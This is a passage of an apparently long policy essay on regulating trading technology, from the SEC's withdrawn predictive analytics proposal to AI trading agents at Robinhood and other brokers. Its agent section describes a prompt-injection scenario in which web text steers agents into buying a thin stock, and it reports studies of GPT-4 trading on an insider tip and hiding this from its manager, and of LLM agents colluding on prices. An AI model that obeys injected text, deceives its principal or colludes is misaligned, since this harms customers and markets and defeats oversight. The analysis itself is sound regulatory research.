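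Mass mailings could also reach a million people, but everyone received the same letter, so one complaint could alert a regulator to the problem. With personalised prompts, each customer sees only their own, which is a good reason for regulators to examine the software, though not necessarily to ban conflicts that a firm discloses.

### The evidence

According to the SEC's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics*, the proposal addressed one of four areas that agency staff had recommended for action in their 2021 report on GameStop. In January 2021, small investors, many using phone apps, had helped push shares in GameStop, a struggling video-game retailer, to extraordinary prices. That August, the SEC asked the public about game-like features and other techniques firms use to engage investors. It received more than 2,300 comments, including one from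 a professional game designer who said investing apps had drawn him into day trading. A legal clinic at Pace University argued that price notifications lead people to check their accounts and trade more often than is good for them. These comments show that the concern was real, but not how common the harm was.

The SEC also cited its 2022 case against Charles Schwab, which advertised its automated advice service as having no advisory fee. The SEC alleged that Schwab had preset each portfolio's cash share at levels that guaranteed revenue for an affiliate, and had not told clients about the conflict. Schwab settled for $187 million without admitting or denying the findings.

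The Schwab case is weak evidence for a rule about predictive technology. People at Schwab chose the cash levels in advance, so the program did not have to predict anything or learn about its customers, and the SEC punished the firm under existing law. The case does support a narrower point about disclosure. If Schwab had explained the conflict properly, the existing rules might have let it keep the same portfolios, whereas the proposal would have required it to show that the cash levels did not put its interests ahead of its clients'.

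### Objections and replies

Hester Peirce, one of the two Republican commissioners who voted against the proposal, made most of the main objections in her dissent, *Through the Looking Glass* (2023). She argued that the definition could cover spreadsheets, mathematical formulas and commonly used software. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) called the proposal "entirely unworkable" and said it ignored existing rules on recommendations.

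The SEC replied that a broad definition only determined which tools a firm had to examine. A firm needed to change a tool only if the tool put the firm's interest first, and attracting new customers did not count as a conflict that required action. But examining tools also takes work. Peirce quoted the agency's estimates of 25 hours of initial work for a firm with simple technology and 350 hours for one with complex technology. She found these hard to reconcile with the process the agency described, and expected small firms to give up useful tools. The larger estimate is about nine weeks of one person's time, which does seem low for testing a model with thousands of factors and documenting every conflict.

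The objection about overlap was right for recommendations, since a broker who e-mailed an AI model's suggestion would have had to comply with both Regulation Best Interest and the new rule. It was not right for prompts that fall short of recommendations, where the two rules overlapped less. In 2021, the North American Securities Administrators Association, which represents state regulators, had suggested that the SEC explain when digital communications count as recommendations, focusing on their effect on investors. Morgan Stanley had said that any new guidance should take the form of technology-neutral adjustments to the existing rules. Either approach could have narrowed the gap without defining a technology.

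The SEC said the proposal was "intended to be technology neutral" because it did not tell firms which technologies to use. It was neutral between programs, but not between programs and people. If an employee telephoned customers to encourage them to trade more often, the new rule would have applied only if the employee was using covered technology. The proposal was closer to neutral in how firms could comply, because they could choose how to remove a conflict, although they had to test the technology and could not rely on disclosure. By contrast, the market access rule covers every order but requires automatic checks.

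Peirce acknowledged that such a broad definition might make the rule technology-neutral. But a broader definition also covered more tools to which the SEC's reasons did not apply, such as an adviser's spreadsheet, which does not send a million messages or learn a customer's weaknesses.

The doubts about legal authority were partly justified. The SEC relied on the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which lets it restrict "certain sales practices, conflicts of interest, and compensation schemes" of brokers and advisers. Peirce asked whether this allowed a rule for brokers that went beyond recommendations. According to Rep. Wagner's office, Republican members of Congress wrote that the agency should seek explicit authority if it wanted to regulate technology. Because the Act mentions sales practices, the SEC has a reasonable case for regulating prompts to retail customers. Its case for protecting private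 fund investors became much weaker in June 2024, when a federal appeals court struck down other SEC rules and held that this part of the Act protects only retail customers.

### The 2017 guidance on automated advisers

Peirce wanted guidance or a public discussion instead of a rule, and the SEC had already issued guidance on automated advice. Robo-advisers are registered investment advisers that use algorithms to give advice online, often with little human contact. In February 2017, the SEC (2017) announced staff guidance on how they could meet their obligations under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. According to Morgan Lewis, the guidance recognised robo-advisers as fiduciaries and covered disclosure, the suitability of their advice and their compliance programmes. The National Law Review reported that staff thought the guidance might also help other registered advisers.

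Guidance was enough to settle which law applied to robo-advisers, because they do what the 1940 Act already regulated. The firm is registered and owes a duty to an identifiable client, so staff only had to explain how that duty works when a questionnaire replaces a conversation. A trading app's prompts were harder to deal with, because staff first had to decide whether the prompts were advice.

Firms did not always follow the guidance. In 2021, SEC examiners reported that they had sent deficiency letters to nearly all the automated advisers they had inspected, most often about areas such as compliance programmes. The SEC also alleged that Schwab misled clients until November 2018, 21 months after the guidance appeared. These failures suggest weak compliance more than a gap in the law, since the SEC could identify them under existing rules.

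### Why the proposal failed

The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, along with 13 others, including the expansion of Regulation SCI. The notice, the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), gives no reason specific to predictive data analytics. Carlton Fields' *One Fell Swoop* links the withdrawals to the regulatory philosophy of the new chairman, Paul Atkins, who had said the agency was "returning rulemaking to regular order". 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration* (2025) points to the change of president and a January executive order that paused pending federal rules.

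The proposal's loss of political support explains its withdrawal but not why the SEC had not adopted it earlier. Comments closed in October 2023, and the commissioners who had voted for the proposal kept their majority for another 15 months. By mid-2024 the agency's published agenda listed a revised proposal instead of a final rule. Even the proposal's supporters apparently accepted that the text needed rewriting, and the definition was the obvious part to revise first.

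The proposal also lacked an incident like Knight Capital's, in which investigators could trace a large loss to a particular program. GameStop drew attention to trading apps, but the SEC did not show that a firm's algorithm had caused the surge by putting the firm's interests first. Harm from prompts is harder to see. If notifications cost ten million customers $20 each a year, the total would be $200 million, more than Schwab paid, but few customers would notice or complain. A 2022 study by the finance professor Brad Barber and his colleagues found that the shares Robinhood's customers bought most heavily on a given day lagged the market by almost 5% over the next 20 trading days. Researchers can therefore measure poor results among app users, but showing how much of the loss came from a firm's prompts is much harder.

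Without the rule, regulators must use existing law against harmful prompts to investors. In 2020, Massachusetts accused Robinhood of violating the state's conduct rule for brokers by using game-like features to encourage frequent trading. Robinhood paid $7.5 million in January 2024 to settle that case and another about a data breach, so no court decided whether the prompts were recommendations.

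## Which conditions led to special rules

Regulators adopted special rules in four of the six cases and withdrew their proposals in the other two. In each case a neutral duty already covered at least part of the problem.

| Case | Neutral duty that already applied | Why it fell short | Where the new rule departs from neutrality | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market access rule | Brokers answered for every order sent under their code | Brokers that gave naked access could not see or stop the orders | Means: automatic checks before trading | Yes, since 2011 |
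| Response to the flash crash | Market-wide halts covered all trading, and brokers gave regulators records on request | The halts assumed a slower crash, and the records did not fit together | Means: price bands, timed pauses and a single database | Halts: yes, with revisions. Database: the SEC proposed a replacement rule in 2026 |
| Regulation SCI | Exchanges needed enough capacity to do their work | The law did not say how much was enough, and advice was voluntary | Scope: the automated systems of certain bodies | Yes, since 2015 |
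| EU algorithmic trading rules | Licensed firms had to manage their risks | In Germany some fast traders needed no licence, and exchanges could not single out a faulty algorithm | Scope and means | Yes, since 2018 |
| Regulation Automated Trading | Futures exchanges had to maintain controls against disruption | The CFTC did not show that it had | Scope and means | No, withdrawn in 2020 for three principles |
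| Predictive data analytics proposal | Advisers and brokers had to put customers first when giving advice | It did not cover prompts that fall short of advice | Mostly scope | No, withdrawn in 2025 |

The last column is biased toward adopted rules, because a proposal lapses if nobody finishes it, while an adopted rule stays in force until someone repeals it. Adopted rules can still end, as when the New York Stock Exchange abolished its collar on program trading after 17 years.

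Eight conditions might explain why regulators wrote these rules or why the rules lasted. Some would make a special rule necessary, and others would make it workable. A public incident may affect when a regulator acts, but it doesn't make a rule necessary or workable.

| Condition | Bears on | Market access | Flash crash | Regulation SCI | EU rules | Regulation AT | Data analytics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
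| Harm faster than a person can step in | Need | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Losses that fall on others | Need | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A duty that firms cannot carry out or regulators cannot check | Need | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Voluntary or exchange-level measures tried and found uneven | Need | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| A control known to work | Workability | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
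| A registered firm through which all the activity passes | Workability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| A definition that people can apply | Workability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| A public incident | Timing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

### Speed and losses to others

Harm does not have to be fast to lead to a special rule. Engineers have hours to work on a failed price feed, and the SEC still adopted Regulation SCI. The speed of harm explains what the rules require better than it explains why they exist. A runaway router does harm in seconds, so the rule requires a machine to stop it. An outage gives people time to act, so the rule requires tests, plans and reports, and leaves most of the methods to the exchange.

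In all six cases, other people lost money or were at risk of losing it, so this condition cannot explain why four rules took effect and two did not. It does explain why regulators did not simply trust firms to protect themselves. The obvious alternative to a special rule is to make a firm pay for the harm it causes, whatever technology it uses.

### Why liability fits trading programs badly

Yadav, a law professor at Vanderbilt, argues in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016) that this alternative works poorly. She sorts the liability standards in securities law into intent, negligence and strict liability.

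Rules against fraud and manipulation test for intent. They suit cases against a program like Sarao's, whose code or pattern of orders shows an intention to deceive, but not one that floods an exchange with orders and cancels them as part of an otherwise lawful strategy. Cases are also slow. The SEC settled its first high-frequency trading manipulation case, against Athena Capital Research, in October 2014, for trading the firm had done in 2009.

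A firm is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care. But a fast program has to rely on predictions that its programmers made before the market opened, so it will sometimes be wrong however careful they were. Yadav cites a count of 18,520 sudden price spikes and crashes between 2006 and 2011, each lasting about a second and a half or less. If regulators tolerate such errors, firms have little reason to prevent them, but if regulators treat every error as careless, they will have far more offenders than they can pursue.

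Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Yadav compares a trading firm with a toy manufacturer that expects 5% of its toys to be defective. The manufacturer can estimate the claims and set money aside, but the trading firm cannot predict when an error will spread or how far. The trading firm's liability may also exceed its assets.

For example, suppose a firm has $10 million of capital, and each year there is a 1% chance that its program will cause other people to lose $200 million. The expected harm is $2 million a year, but the firm's own expected cost is only $100,000 because it cannot pay more than $10 million. It therefore has no financial reason to spend $500,000 a year on a control that would prevent the accident, even though the expected harm is four times that amount. A limit that stops the program before it can lose $10 million solves the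 problem, because the firm can then pay for any damage it does.

Yadav also classifies the market access rule and Regulation SCI as negligence standards, since both require controls that are "reasonably designed". A regulator would judge a firm by that standard after a failure. But an automatic limit blocks a bad order whether or not anyone was careless, so the market access rule depends less on liability than her classification suggests.

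Knight Capital fits her argument less well than she implies, because its own loss was large enough to give it a strong incentive to avoid the error. Goldman Sachs fits better. In August 2013, one of its programs mistakenly bought about 800,000 options contracts in 17 minutes. The exchanges cancelled trades, so the firms on the other side gave up their profits and Goldman avoided most of the loss. The two firms made similar mistakes, but the exchanges' cancellation rules largely determined who bore the losses.

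She proposes making exchanges pay, regardless of fault, when a trader cannot cover the harm it causes through them, with a shared fund as a backstop. Exchanges see the trading first and can stop it, but they also earn fees from the traders they would have to stop. None of the six rules went as far as no-fault liability for exchanges. The CFTC's 2020 principles put the main duty on exchanges, but required them only to have reasonable rules and controls.

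Diamantis (2021) argues in *Algorithms Acting Badly* that liability requires an injurious act and only people can act, and he looks to corporate law for a solution. This is less of a problem for financial regulators, who hold the registered firm responsible for an order whoever or whatever created it. *Just Strict Liability* defends liability without traditional fault, arguing that giving a machine a task that calls for human care can itself be a wrong. This approach would make it easier to hold a firm liable, but the firm still couldn't pay more than it owns.

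*The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (2026) argues that antitrust law, which is technology-neutral, can already reach pricing algorithms that keep prices high without any agreement between the companies using them. A court has time to decide whether this is right while the high prices continue, and can order the companies to stop. Knight's router ran for only 45 minutes, which was too short for anyone to go to court.

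### Duties that nobody could check

The best predictor of adoption among the needs for special rules is a duty that firms could not carry out or regulators could not check. In all four cases where special rules were adopted, a broker, an exchange or a regulator lacked the information or the power to make the existing duty work.

There is less evidence about the withdrawn proposals. A futures exchange sees every order for its contracts and already had to maintain controls such as trading pauses. Brian Quintenz, who voted to withdraw Regulation AT, wrote in a statement published by the CFTC that surveys by the industry's trade association had found widespread use of price limits and trading halts since 2010. He added that CME met and in places exceeded eight recommendations from the international body of securities regulators. Much of this evidence came from the industry, but the CFTC had little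 evidence to the contrary.

Uyeda (2023), one of the two commissioners who voted against the predictive data analytics proposal, objected that recent rules already covered conflicts of interest thoroughly. That was largely true of recommendations but not of prompts, and extending the existing duty to prompts would probably have been easier than creating a new one.

Most of the adopted rules also followed voluntary measures that had failed. For 24 years before the SEC proposed Regulation SCI, exchanges could ignore its advice on capacity. Before the market access rule, each exchange had its own requirements, and the SEC wanted a single standard partly to stop firms from exploiting the differences. That reason is weaker for futures, because a contract usually trades on one exchange.

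Heath Tarbert, the CFTC's chairman in 2020, argued more generally that principles work better than detailed rules for sophisticated institutions that a regulator supervises continuously and that understand their own risks better than the regulator does. The stock exchanges of the 1990s fitted that description, yet Nasdaq failed to build the capacity that SEC staff had recommended. Tarbert would reply that his principles are binding, while the SEC's advice was not. So his theory may justify letting exchanges choose their methods, but not letting them choose whether to comply.

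### What made a rule workable

Most of the adopted rules required something that firms or exchanges already did. Most brokers already checked orders before trading, or nearly did. CME had successfully paused the E-Mini market during the flash crash, and the New York Stock Exchange had run a stress test in 1988. The exception is the consolidated audit trail, a kind of database that nobody had built before. Its 2025 budget was more than four times the SEC's original estimate, and it is the only adopted measure that a regulator has proposed to replace.

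Under the predictive data analytics proposal, firms could have removed their revenue as an input to a simple formula, such as the one that ranked three funds, but nobody had shown how to find and neutralise a conflict of interest in a large model.

Regulators can inspect and fine a registered firm, but the kind of firm varies by rule. Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal* (2020) points out that the market access rule places its controls at the broker, while the CFTC's principles place theirs at the exchange. Regulation AT would also have covered unregistered trading firms, as Germany's law already did. Having a registered firm to regulate was not enough to produce a special rule, though, because the analytics proposal applied only to registered brokers and advisers and was never adopted.

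The US rules that took effect differ most clearly from those that did not in that none of them has to define an algorithm. The market access rule depends on where an order enters the market, price bands depend on the price, and Regulation SCI lists the bodies it covers. The scope of the market access rule has therefore aged well. According to FINRA, it even covers crypto assets that meet the legal definition of a security, which barely existed when the SEC wrote the rule.

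Both withdrawn proposals defined a technology, but so does the EU's law, which has lasted. The EU's definition depends on whether a program set an order's price, size or timing. The definition of "covered technology" depended on whether a process predicted or guided an investor's behaviour. AIMA, a trade body for hedge funds and similar managers, noted that it could include lookup tables and correlation matrices. A compliance officer can check how an order was set much more easily than what a spreadsheet is for.

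Of the conditions that make a rule workable, the analytics proposal had only a registered firm. Regulation AT mostly had them, except in its registration and source-code provisions, which depended on reaching firms the CFTC did not already supervise. Its greater weakness was that it was not clearly needed, since exchanges already had a duty and seemed to be carrying it out.

### Crises as an explanation

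A different explanation is that governments regulate after a shock, whatever the merits of the rule. The Yale law professor Roberta Romano calls this the "iron law" of financial regulation. According to her *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, Congress legislates in a crisis while it knows little about what happened, and it adopts ready-made solutions that often fit badly. Flaws follow because markets keep changing, and the law is then hard to revise or repeal.

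Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, tested the claim on 25 important US banking laws passed between 1927 and 2010. She counted a law as crisis-driven if Congress passed it during one of three banking crises or within two years afterwards. This gave ten crisis laws and fifteen others. Using a statistical test, she found that the crisis laws were clustered in time and the others were not. That result is weaker than it looks, because laws chosen for falling in three short periods will be clustered by definition.

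Her second test avoids this by measuring whether Congress was more likely to pass any important banking law in a crisis year. Her estimate implies that the odds were about 3.9 times as high in those years (e^1.35), with a 95% range of roughly 1.3 to 11. Crisis laws also contained more regulation and led to more of it afterwards, though one of the three crises had a much smaller effect. The evidence for an association between crises and regulation is fairly good, but it concerns banking statutes, and most of the six cases are agency rules about trading.

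The six cases support the theory only in part. Regulators announced trading pauses within weeks of the flash crash, using an idea that dated from 1987, and the SEC proposed the audit trail less than three weeks after the crash. The cost overruns and the replacement proposal that followed look much like Romano's later steps. But the SEC had proposed the market access rule almost four months before the crash. GAO had recommended a capacity rule before the attacks of 11 September 2001, yet even after the attacks, regulators did not adopt one for more than a decade. GameStop's surge led to a proposal that failed.

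Romano also offers a reason why the adopted rules survived. Once large firms have paid to comply, they have less reason to seek repeal, because the cost discourages new competitors. She quotes Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, saying that regulation "acts as a bit of a moat around our business". A rule's survival is therefore weak evidence that it works.

However, regulators have repeatedly revised the trading halts, and they replaced the temporary pilot that introduced single-stock pauses. This fits Romano's preferred remedy of periodically reassessing old rules. She does not claim that rules written after a crisis are bad. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) attributes that inference to a prominent group of scholars who treat the conditions in which Congress passes financial laws as evidence of the laws' defects. A rule's origin may be a reason to review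 it, but it does not settle whether the rule works.

### Elections and lobbying

The make-up of the commissions explains when they withdrew the proposals. Both SEC commissioners who had opposed the analytics proposal in 2023 were still in office when the SEC withdrew it in a batch of 14. Proskauer wrote that most observers already doubted the new Commission would adopt any of the 14. The CFTC proposed Regulation AT unanimously but voted along party lines to drop it.

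Timing may matter as much as party. Adopting a complicated rule takes a year or two, and the two withdrawn proposals came late in a presidential term.

| US proposal | Date proposed | Time to adoption | Time left before the presidency changed party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access rule | January 2010 | 10 months | 7 years |
| Consolidated audit trail | May 2010 | 26 months | 6 years 8 months |
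| Regulation SCI | March 2013 | 20 months | 3 years 10 months |
| Regulation Automated Trading | December 2015 | Never adopted | 13 months |
| Predictive data analytics | July 2023 | Never adopted | 18 months |

Adopting Regulation SCI took more time than either withdrawn proposal had before the president changed. Timing relative to a change of president therefore fits the five US cases at least as well as any of the eight conditions does. The two explanations overlap, since a proposal that needs rewriting takes longer and is more likely to be pending at an election. The CFTC spent much of its 13 months before the change revising Regulation AT, and the SEC was planning a revised analytics proposal by mid-2024.

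The SEC's withdrawal of its proposal to extend Regulation SCI to large brokers is good evidence that politics can block a workable rule. The proposal had a clear size test, and exchanges had used similar controls since 2015.

The remaining explanation is industry lobbying. Nearly all of the 47 comment letters on the market access rule supported its aim, while most of the 100 letters on Regulation AT raised objections. The Insured Retirement Institute, an insurance industry body, told 401(k) Specialist that it had "strongly advocated" withdrawing or substantially revising the SEC proposals it opposed, including the one on analytics. The CFTC also drew on advice from FIA members for the principles that replaced Regulation AT.

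Industry opposition did not always succeed, however. Brokers complained about the audit trail for more than a decade and still had to report to it and help pay for it. Firms had less reason to fight the market access rule because most already had the controls, and those that checked their customers' orders may have been glad to see naked access banned. So firms may support a rule because it is workable, and their support may also help get it adopted.

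### How far six cases can go

Six cases are too few to rank eight conditions, which could combine in 256 ways even if each were simply present or absent. The cases are also not independent, because the SEC wrote or helped write four of the rules and the flash crash influenced at least four. Some entries in the table of conditions are debatable, and it is easier to judge a proposal's definition unworkable after the regulator has withdrawn the proposal.

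The most important limitation is how the cases were selected. In all six, a regulator thought a special rule was worth proposing, so they show little about why regulators usually don't propose one. Much of the automation along an order's path, for example, went ahead without a special rule. A better test would compare that automation with the six cases.

SEC staff issued only guidance for automated investment advisers. Many firms broke the existing duties, but examiners could still apply them. This supports the idea that special rules arise when nobody can carry out or check existing duties, although it is only one more case.

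## AI agents that trade: how far existing rules reach

An AI trading agent is an AI system that chooses and places trades for a person or firm without someone approving each one. Robo-advisers keep customers in portfolios that a registered firm has designed. In 2026 several brokerages went further and let customers hand their trading to general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. US regulators do not appear to have written a special rule for these agents, so any regulation of them has to come from rules made for earlier kinds of automation.

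### What the brokerages offer

In May 2026, Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents to its platform through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI systems use other companies' software. The examples in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* range from buying $100 of a share whenever it falls by 2% in a day to building a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. The agent makes almost none of the decisions in the first example and nearly all of them in the second. Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that eToro, Public and Coinbase also let customers connect agents.

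On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced agents inside its own app, which customers can use without connecting anything. By then, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, and the agents were using Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts calls these uses transactions, but the tools in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* include looking up a price or an account balance. The average is about 200 uses per account each day, most of them probably look-ups.

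The original service handled only shares. Finder reports that agents can now also place options and crypto orders, though not short sales or options trades with several parts. For customers who want an agent to trade futures, Finder points to another broker, Webull.

Robinhood restrains agents mainly by limiting the money they can use. Each agent trades in a separate account and cannot spend anything outside it, though a connected agent can still read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. With the built-in agents, customers approve each trade unless they switch that setting off. While approval is on, a built-in agent does not strictly count as an AI trading agent, because the customer makes the final decision.

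Robinhood also lets customers disable an agent instantly, but the agent may already have submitted an order. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* covers employees who tested the built-in agent before its release. Under its terms, pausing the agent stops new instructions but leaves submitted orders in place, and testers can schedule tasks as often as every minute. The kill function that the EU requires of algorithmic trading firms is stronger because it must be able to cancel every open order.

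### One order and the checks it meets

Suppose a customer has $8,000 in an agent's account and asks it to buy $500 of a share priced at $40. The agent can make several kinds of mistake. The broker-dealer that sends the order to an exchange must run the automatic checks required by the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5. With ordinary settings, those checks would give the results below.

| What the agent does | Do the checks stop it? |
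|---|---|
| Orders 500 shares, worth $20,000 | Yes, the account holds only $8,000 |
| Offers $400 a share | Yes, the price is far from the market |
| Sends the same order six times in a second | Probably, as apparent duplicates |
| Orders 150 shares, worth $6,000 | No |
| Buys a company with a similar name | No |
| Buys because of a false report online | No |

The checks protect the broker and the market from orders that look wrong. The last three orders look normal, and only someone who knows what the customer wanted could object to them. The customer might do so if the approval setting is on. A connected agent can simulate an order and read the warnings before placing it, but the simulation has no record of what the customer wanted either.

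Some of this does not apply to many retail orders. If a market maker fills the order from its own holdings, the order never reaches an exchange or alternative trading system, so the market access rule does not cover it. The broker still has to supervise its business, and it has a commercial reason to check that the customer can pay.

Agents also create a new way to attack customers, called prompt injection. An agent that reads web pages for investment ideas may come across text that an attacker wrote to look like an instruction. Suppose a page tells agents to buy a share that normally trades $1 million a day, and 500 agents each buy $1,000 of it. That adds $500,000 of demand, half a normal day's trading, and the attacker can sell shares to those buyers. Each order is small, affordable and close to the market price. The attacker has broken existing law against manipulation, but no rule requires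 anyone to stop the orders.

The law on misconduct is harder to apply when the agent itself misbehaves. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 run a simulated trading desk and gave it an insider tip, along with a warning that management disapproved of insider trading. The model usually traded on the tip and then hid the reason from its manager. GPT-4 is an old model, and the researchers built the scenario to tempt it. But pre-trade checks would not have caught the trade, because an insider's purchase looks like any other. Robinhood's terms for its employee testers made the user responsible to the company for manipulative patterns in the agent's orders, whether intended or not. A prosecutor would still have to show intent, and the user may not have known about the orders.

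### Ten thousand small sales

Price, size and credit checks apply to one customer at a time. If 10,000 customers rely on the same AI model and each sells $5,000 of the same share within a minute, together they sell $50 million. Every order still passes, because it is small, the customer owns the shares, and it does not duplicate another order from the same account.

The effect of the $50 million in sales depends on how heavily the share trades. Shares in a very large company might trade $10 billion a day, or about $26 million a minute over the 390-minute US trading day, so the market could absorb the sales in roughly two minutes of normal trading. For a company whose shares trade $200 million a day, the sales would be a quarter of the day's volume.

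Suppose buyers of the smaller company's shares have placed orders worth $8 million at prices up to 5% below the market. The first 1,600 accounts to sell use up those orders. The price then hits the 5% price band with 8,400 accounts still waiting to sell $42 million, and trading soon pauses for five minutes. The pause gives buyers time to notice that the share is cheap and that there is no news, but it also gives the agents time to interpret the fall as bad news and sell something else.

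Existing rules limit the damage through the one control that does not depend on who sent an order or why. But it acts only after the price has fallen, and the early sellers and anyone with a stop-loss order bear the cost.

Nobody is well placed to act sooner. A broker can add up its own customers' orders but cannot see those at other brokers. An exchange can see which member sent each order, but not which AI model the customer used. The model's developer might see similar requests from customers of several brokers, but securities law does not clearly require it to look. Regulators can reconstruct the sales afterwards from the consolidated audit trail, which identifies customers but not the model that advised them.

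A broker could cap the total that its agents sell in one share, but the cap would also block customers who were selling for good reasons on a day of bad news. It could instead delay each agent's order by a random time of up to 30 minutes. That would spread the $50 million to about $1.7 million a minute, still more than three times the smaller company's normal volume. Whenever the price was really falling, the delay would leave customers selling at a lower price, and the broker would have to reconcile the delay with its duty of best execution.

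In the example, one in fifteen of Robinhood's 150,000 agent accounts would have to hold the same share and sell it at the same moment. This is unlikely at the current scale because customers give their agents different instructions. If all 29 million of the company's customers used agents, only about one in 2,900 would have to sell together. Agents may also be more likely to trade at the same time than to choose the same trade. Robinhood plans a feature called Loops that can check the market every morning and trade if certain conditions hold, and many customers will presumably schedule it for the same few minutes around the open.

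Speed matters less for AI agents than it did for Knight's router. Michael Selig, the CFTC's chairman, has described AI systems trading "at speeds and volumes far beyond human capacity", according to The Block's *'America is now the crypto capital of the world,' CFTC's Selig says*, but an agent that takes several seconds to decide on each order is slower than the programs of 2010. The new risk is that agents might make the same decision for many accounts.

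### Do similar models trade alike?

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on four-option questions would agree a third of the time. Customers who choose models from different developers are therefore less independent of one another than they appear. The study used exam questions, so it doesn't show whether the models' trades would also overlap.

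In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), economists at the Federal Reserve, used AI models to repeat a herding experiment previously run with professional traders. Participants received private hints about an asset's value and could see what others had done. The AI models made the rational choice in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals, and were less inclined to copy others.

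That result is reassuring about imitation, but 10,000 agents can sell together without imitating each other. Each participant in the experiment had a different hint, whereas agents that run on one model and read the same news have roughly the same hint, and a rational response would be the same for all of them.

In August 2007, before trading agents built on language models, US funds that picked shares by computer suffered sudden losses while the overall market moved little. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) simulated a simple strategy of buying recent losers and selling recent winners. The strategy lost about 6.9% in three days and regained 5.9% on the fourth. Khandani and Lo suggested that one large fund had sold in a hurry and pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds also held, though their data did not identify the seller. The funds had not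 agreed to act together, and brokers' limits were not relevant because each fund traded within its means.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee also warned in April 2025 that firms using similar AI models could take similar positions and sell together under stress. Evidence from real AI-run portfolios is still limited. The International Monetary Fund reported in 2024 that exchange-traded funds run with AI replaced their holdings about once a month, whereas other actively managed share funds took more than a year. Faster trading gives such funds more chances to move together, but there were few of them.

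Predictable agents may also cost their owners money. Market makers pay Robinhood for customers' orders, and The Information points out that agents' orders might be worth more to these firms if the agents' strategies are easy to anticipate. The orders could be worth less if agents react to news faster than people do.

### Collusion without an agreement

A nearly opposite worry is that trading programs might learn to hold back. Two traders who both know a share is underpriced would earn more if each bought less, because their purchases push the price up. Suppose the share trades at $100 and they know it is worth $110. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

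| What they do | Price | Profit of each trader |
|---|---|---|
| Both compete, buying 3,333 shares each | $106.67 | $11,111 |
| Both hold back, buying 2,500 each | $105.00 | $12,500 |
| One buys 2,500 and the other buys 3,750 | $106.25 | $9,375 and $14,063 |

A trader who breaks the arrangement gains $1,563 once. If the other trader then competes fully for two rounds, the first loses $1,389 in each, and so loses money overall. Human traders would need some understanding to sustain this arrangement. The experiments test whether programs can reach it by trial and error.

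*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether programs that set shop prices would learn to collude. The programs used Q-learning, which records how much profit each action has earned in each situation and gradually favours the most profitable. Two programs usually captured 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn over competing firms. With four programs, the share fell to 56%. When the researchers forced one of two programs to cut its price, the other cut its own, and prices then climbed back.

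*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested trading programs in a simulated financial market. The programs received information about an asset's true value and traded alongside others who bought and sold at random, while a market maker set the price. Without communicating or being instructed to cooperate, the programs learned to trade cautiously and earned more than they would have under competition. Prices reflected less of the programs' information, and the market became less liquid.

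They found two ways for this to happen. When there was little random trading, a program could infer from the price that another had traded too heavily, and it retaliated, much as in the table. With more random trading, the programs could not infer this from the price, but they reached a similar result through a flaw in how they learned. An aggressive trade sometimes lost money by bad luck, and the program stopped trying it. Since all the programs learned in the same way, they all ended up trading cautiously. The second mechanism is more troubling for a regulator because no program retaliates against another and the code contains no strategy to find.

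Language models can settle on high prices without long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of agents based on GPT-4 set prices over 300 rounds, and the prices ended up well above the competitive level. Q-learning programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to do the same. Small, apparently harmless changes to the instructions raised or lowered the GPT-4 agents' prices. The agents' written plans included avoiding a price war.

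All of this evidence comes from simulations with a handful of participants. Real share markets have thousands, and a newcomer could profit by trading against the cautious programs. The result with four sellers suggests that the effect weakens as the number of participants grows. It therefore matters more for a few well-informed trading firms, or for thinly traded assets, than for millions of small investors.

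Existing rules would still be hard to apply to collusion between trading programs. US law on price-fixing generally requires an agreement and the law on manipulation requires intent, and in these experiments the programs colluded without either. Rule 15c3-5 wouldn't catch the collusion because it blocks orders that are too large, and colluding programs send orders that are too small. A supervisor would have to estimate how much the programs would have traded without colluding, which nobody can observe outside a simulation.

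### Where regulators and Congress stand

Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, told a meeting of US financial regulators on 4 March 2026 that the agency's "mandate to protect investors is technology neutral". *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets* shows that he was talking about fraud and did not mention trading agents. In a passage on what public companies should disclose, he also argued against prescriptive mandates for each new technology. He will probably take the same approach to trading agents, but he had not yet had to apply it to them when he spoke, because Robinhood's service began almost three months later.

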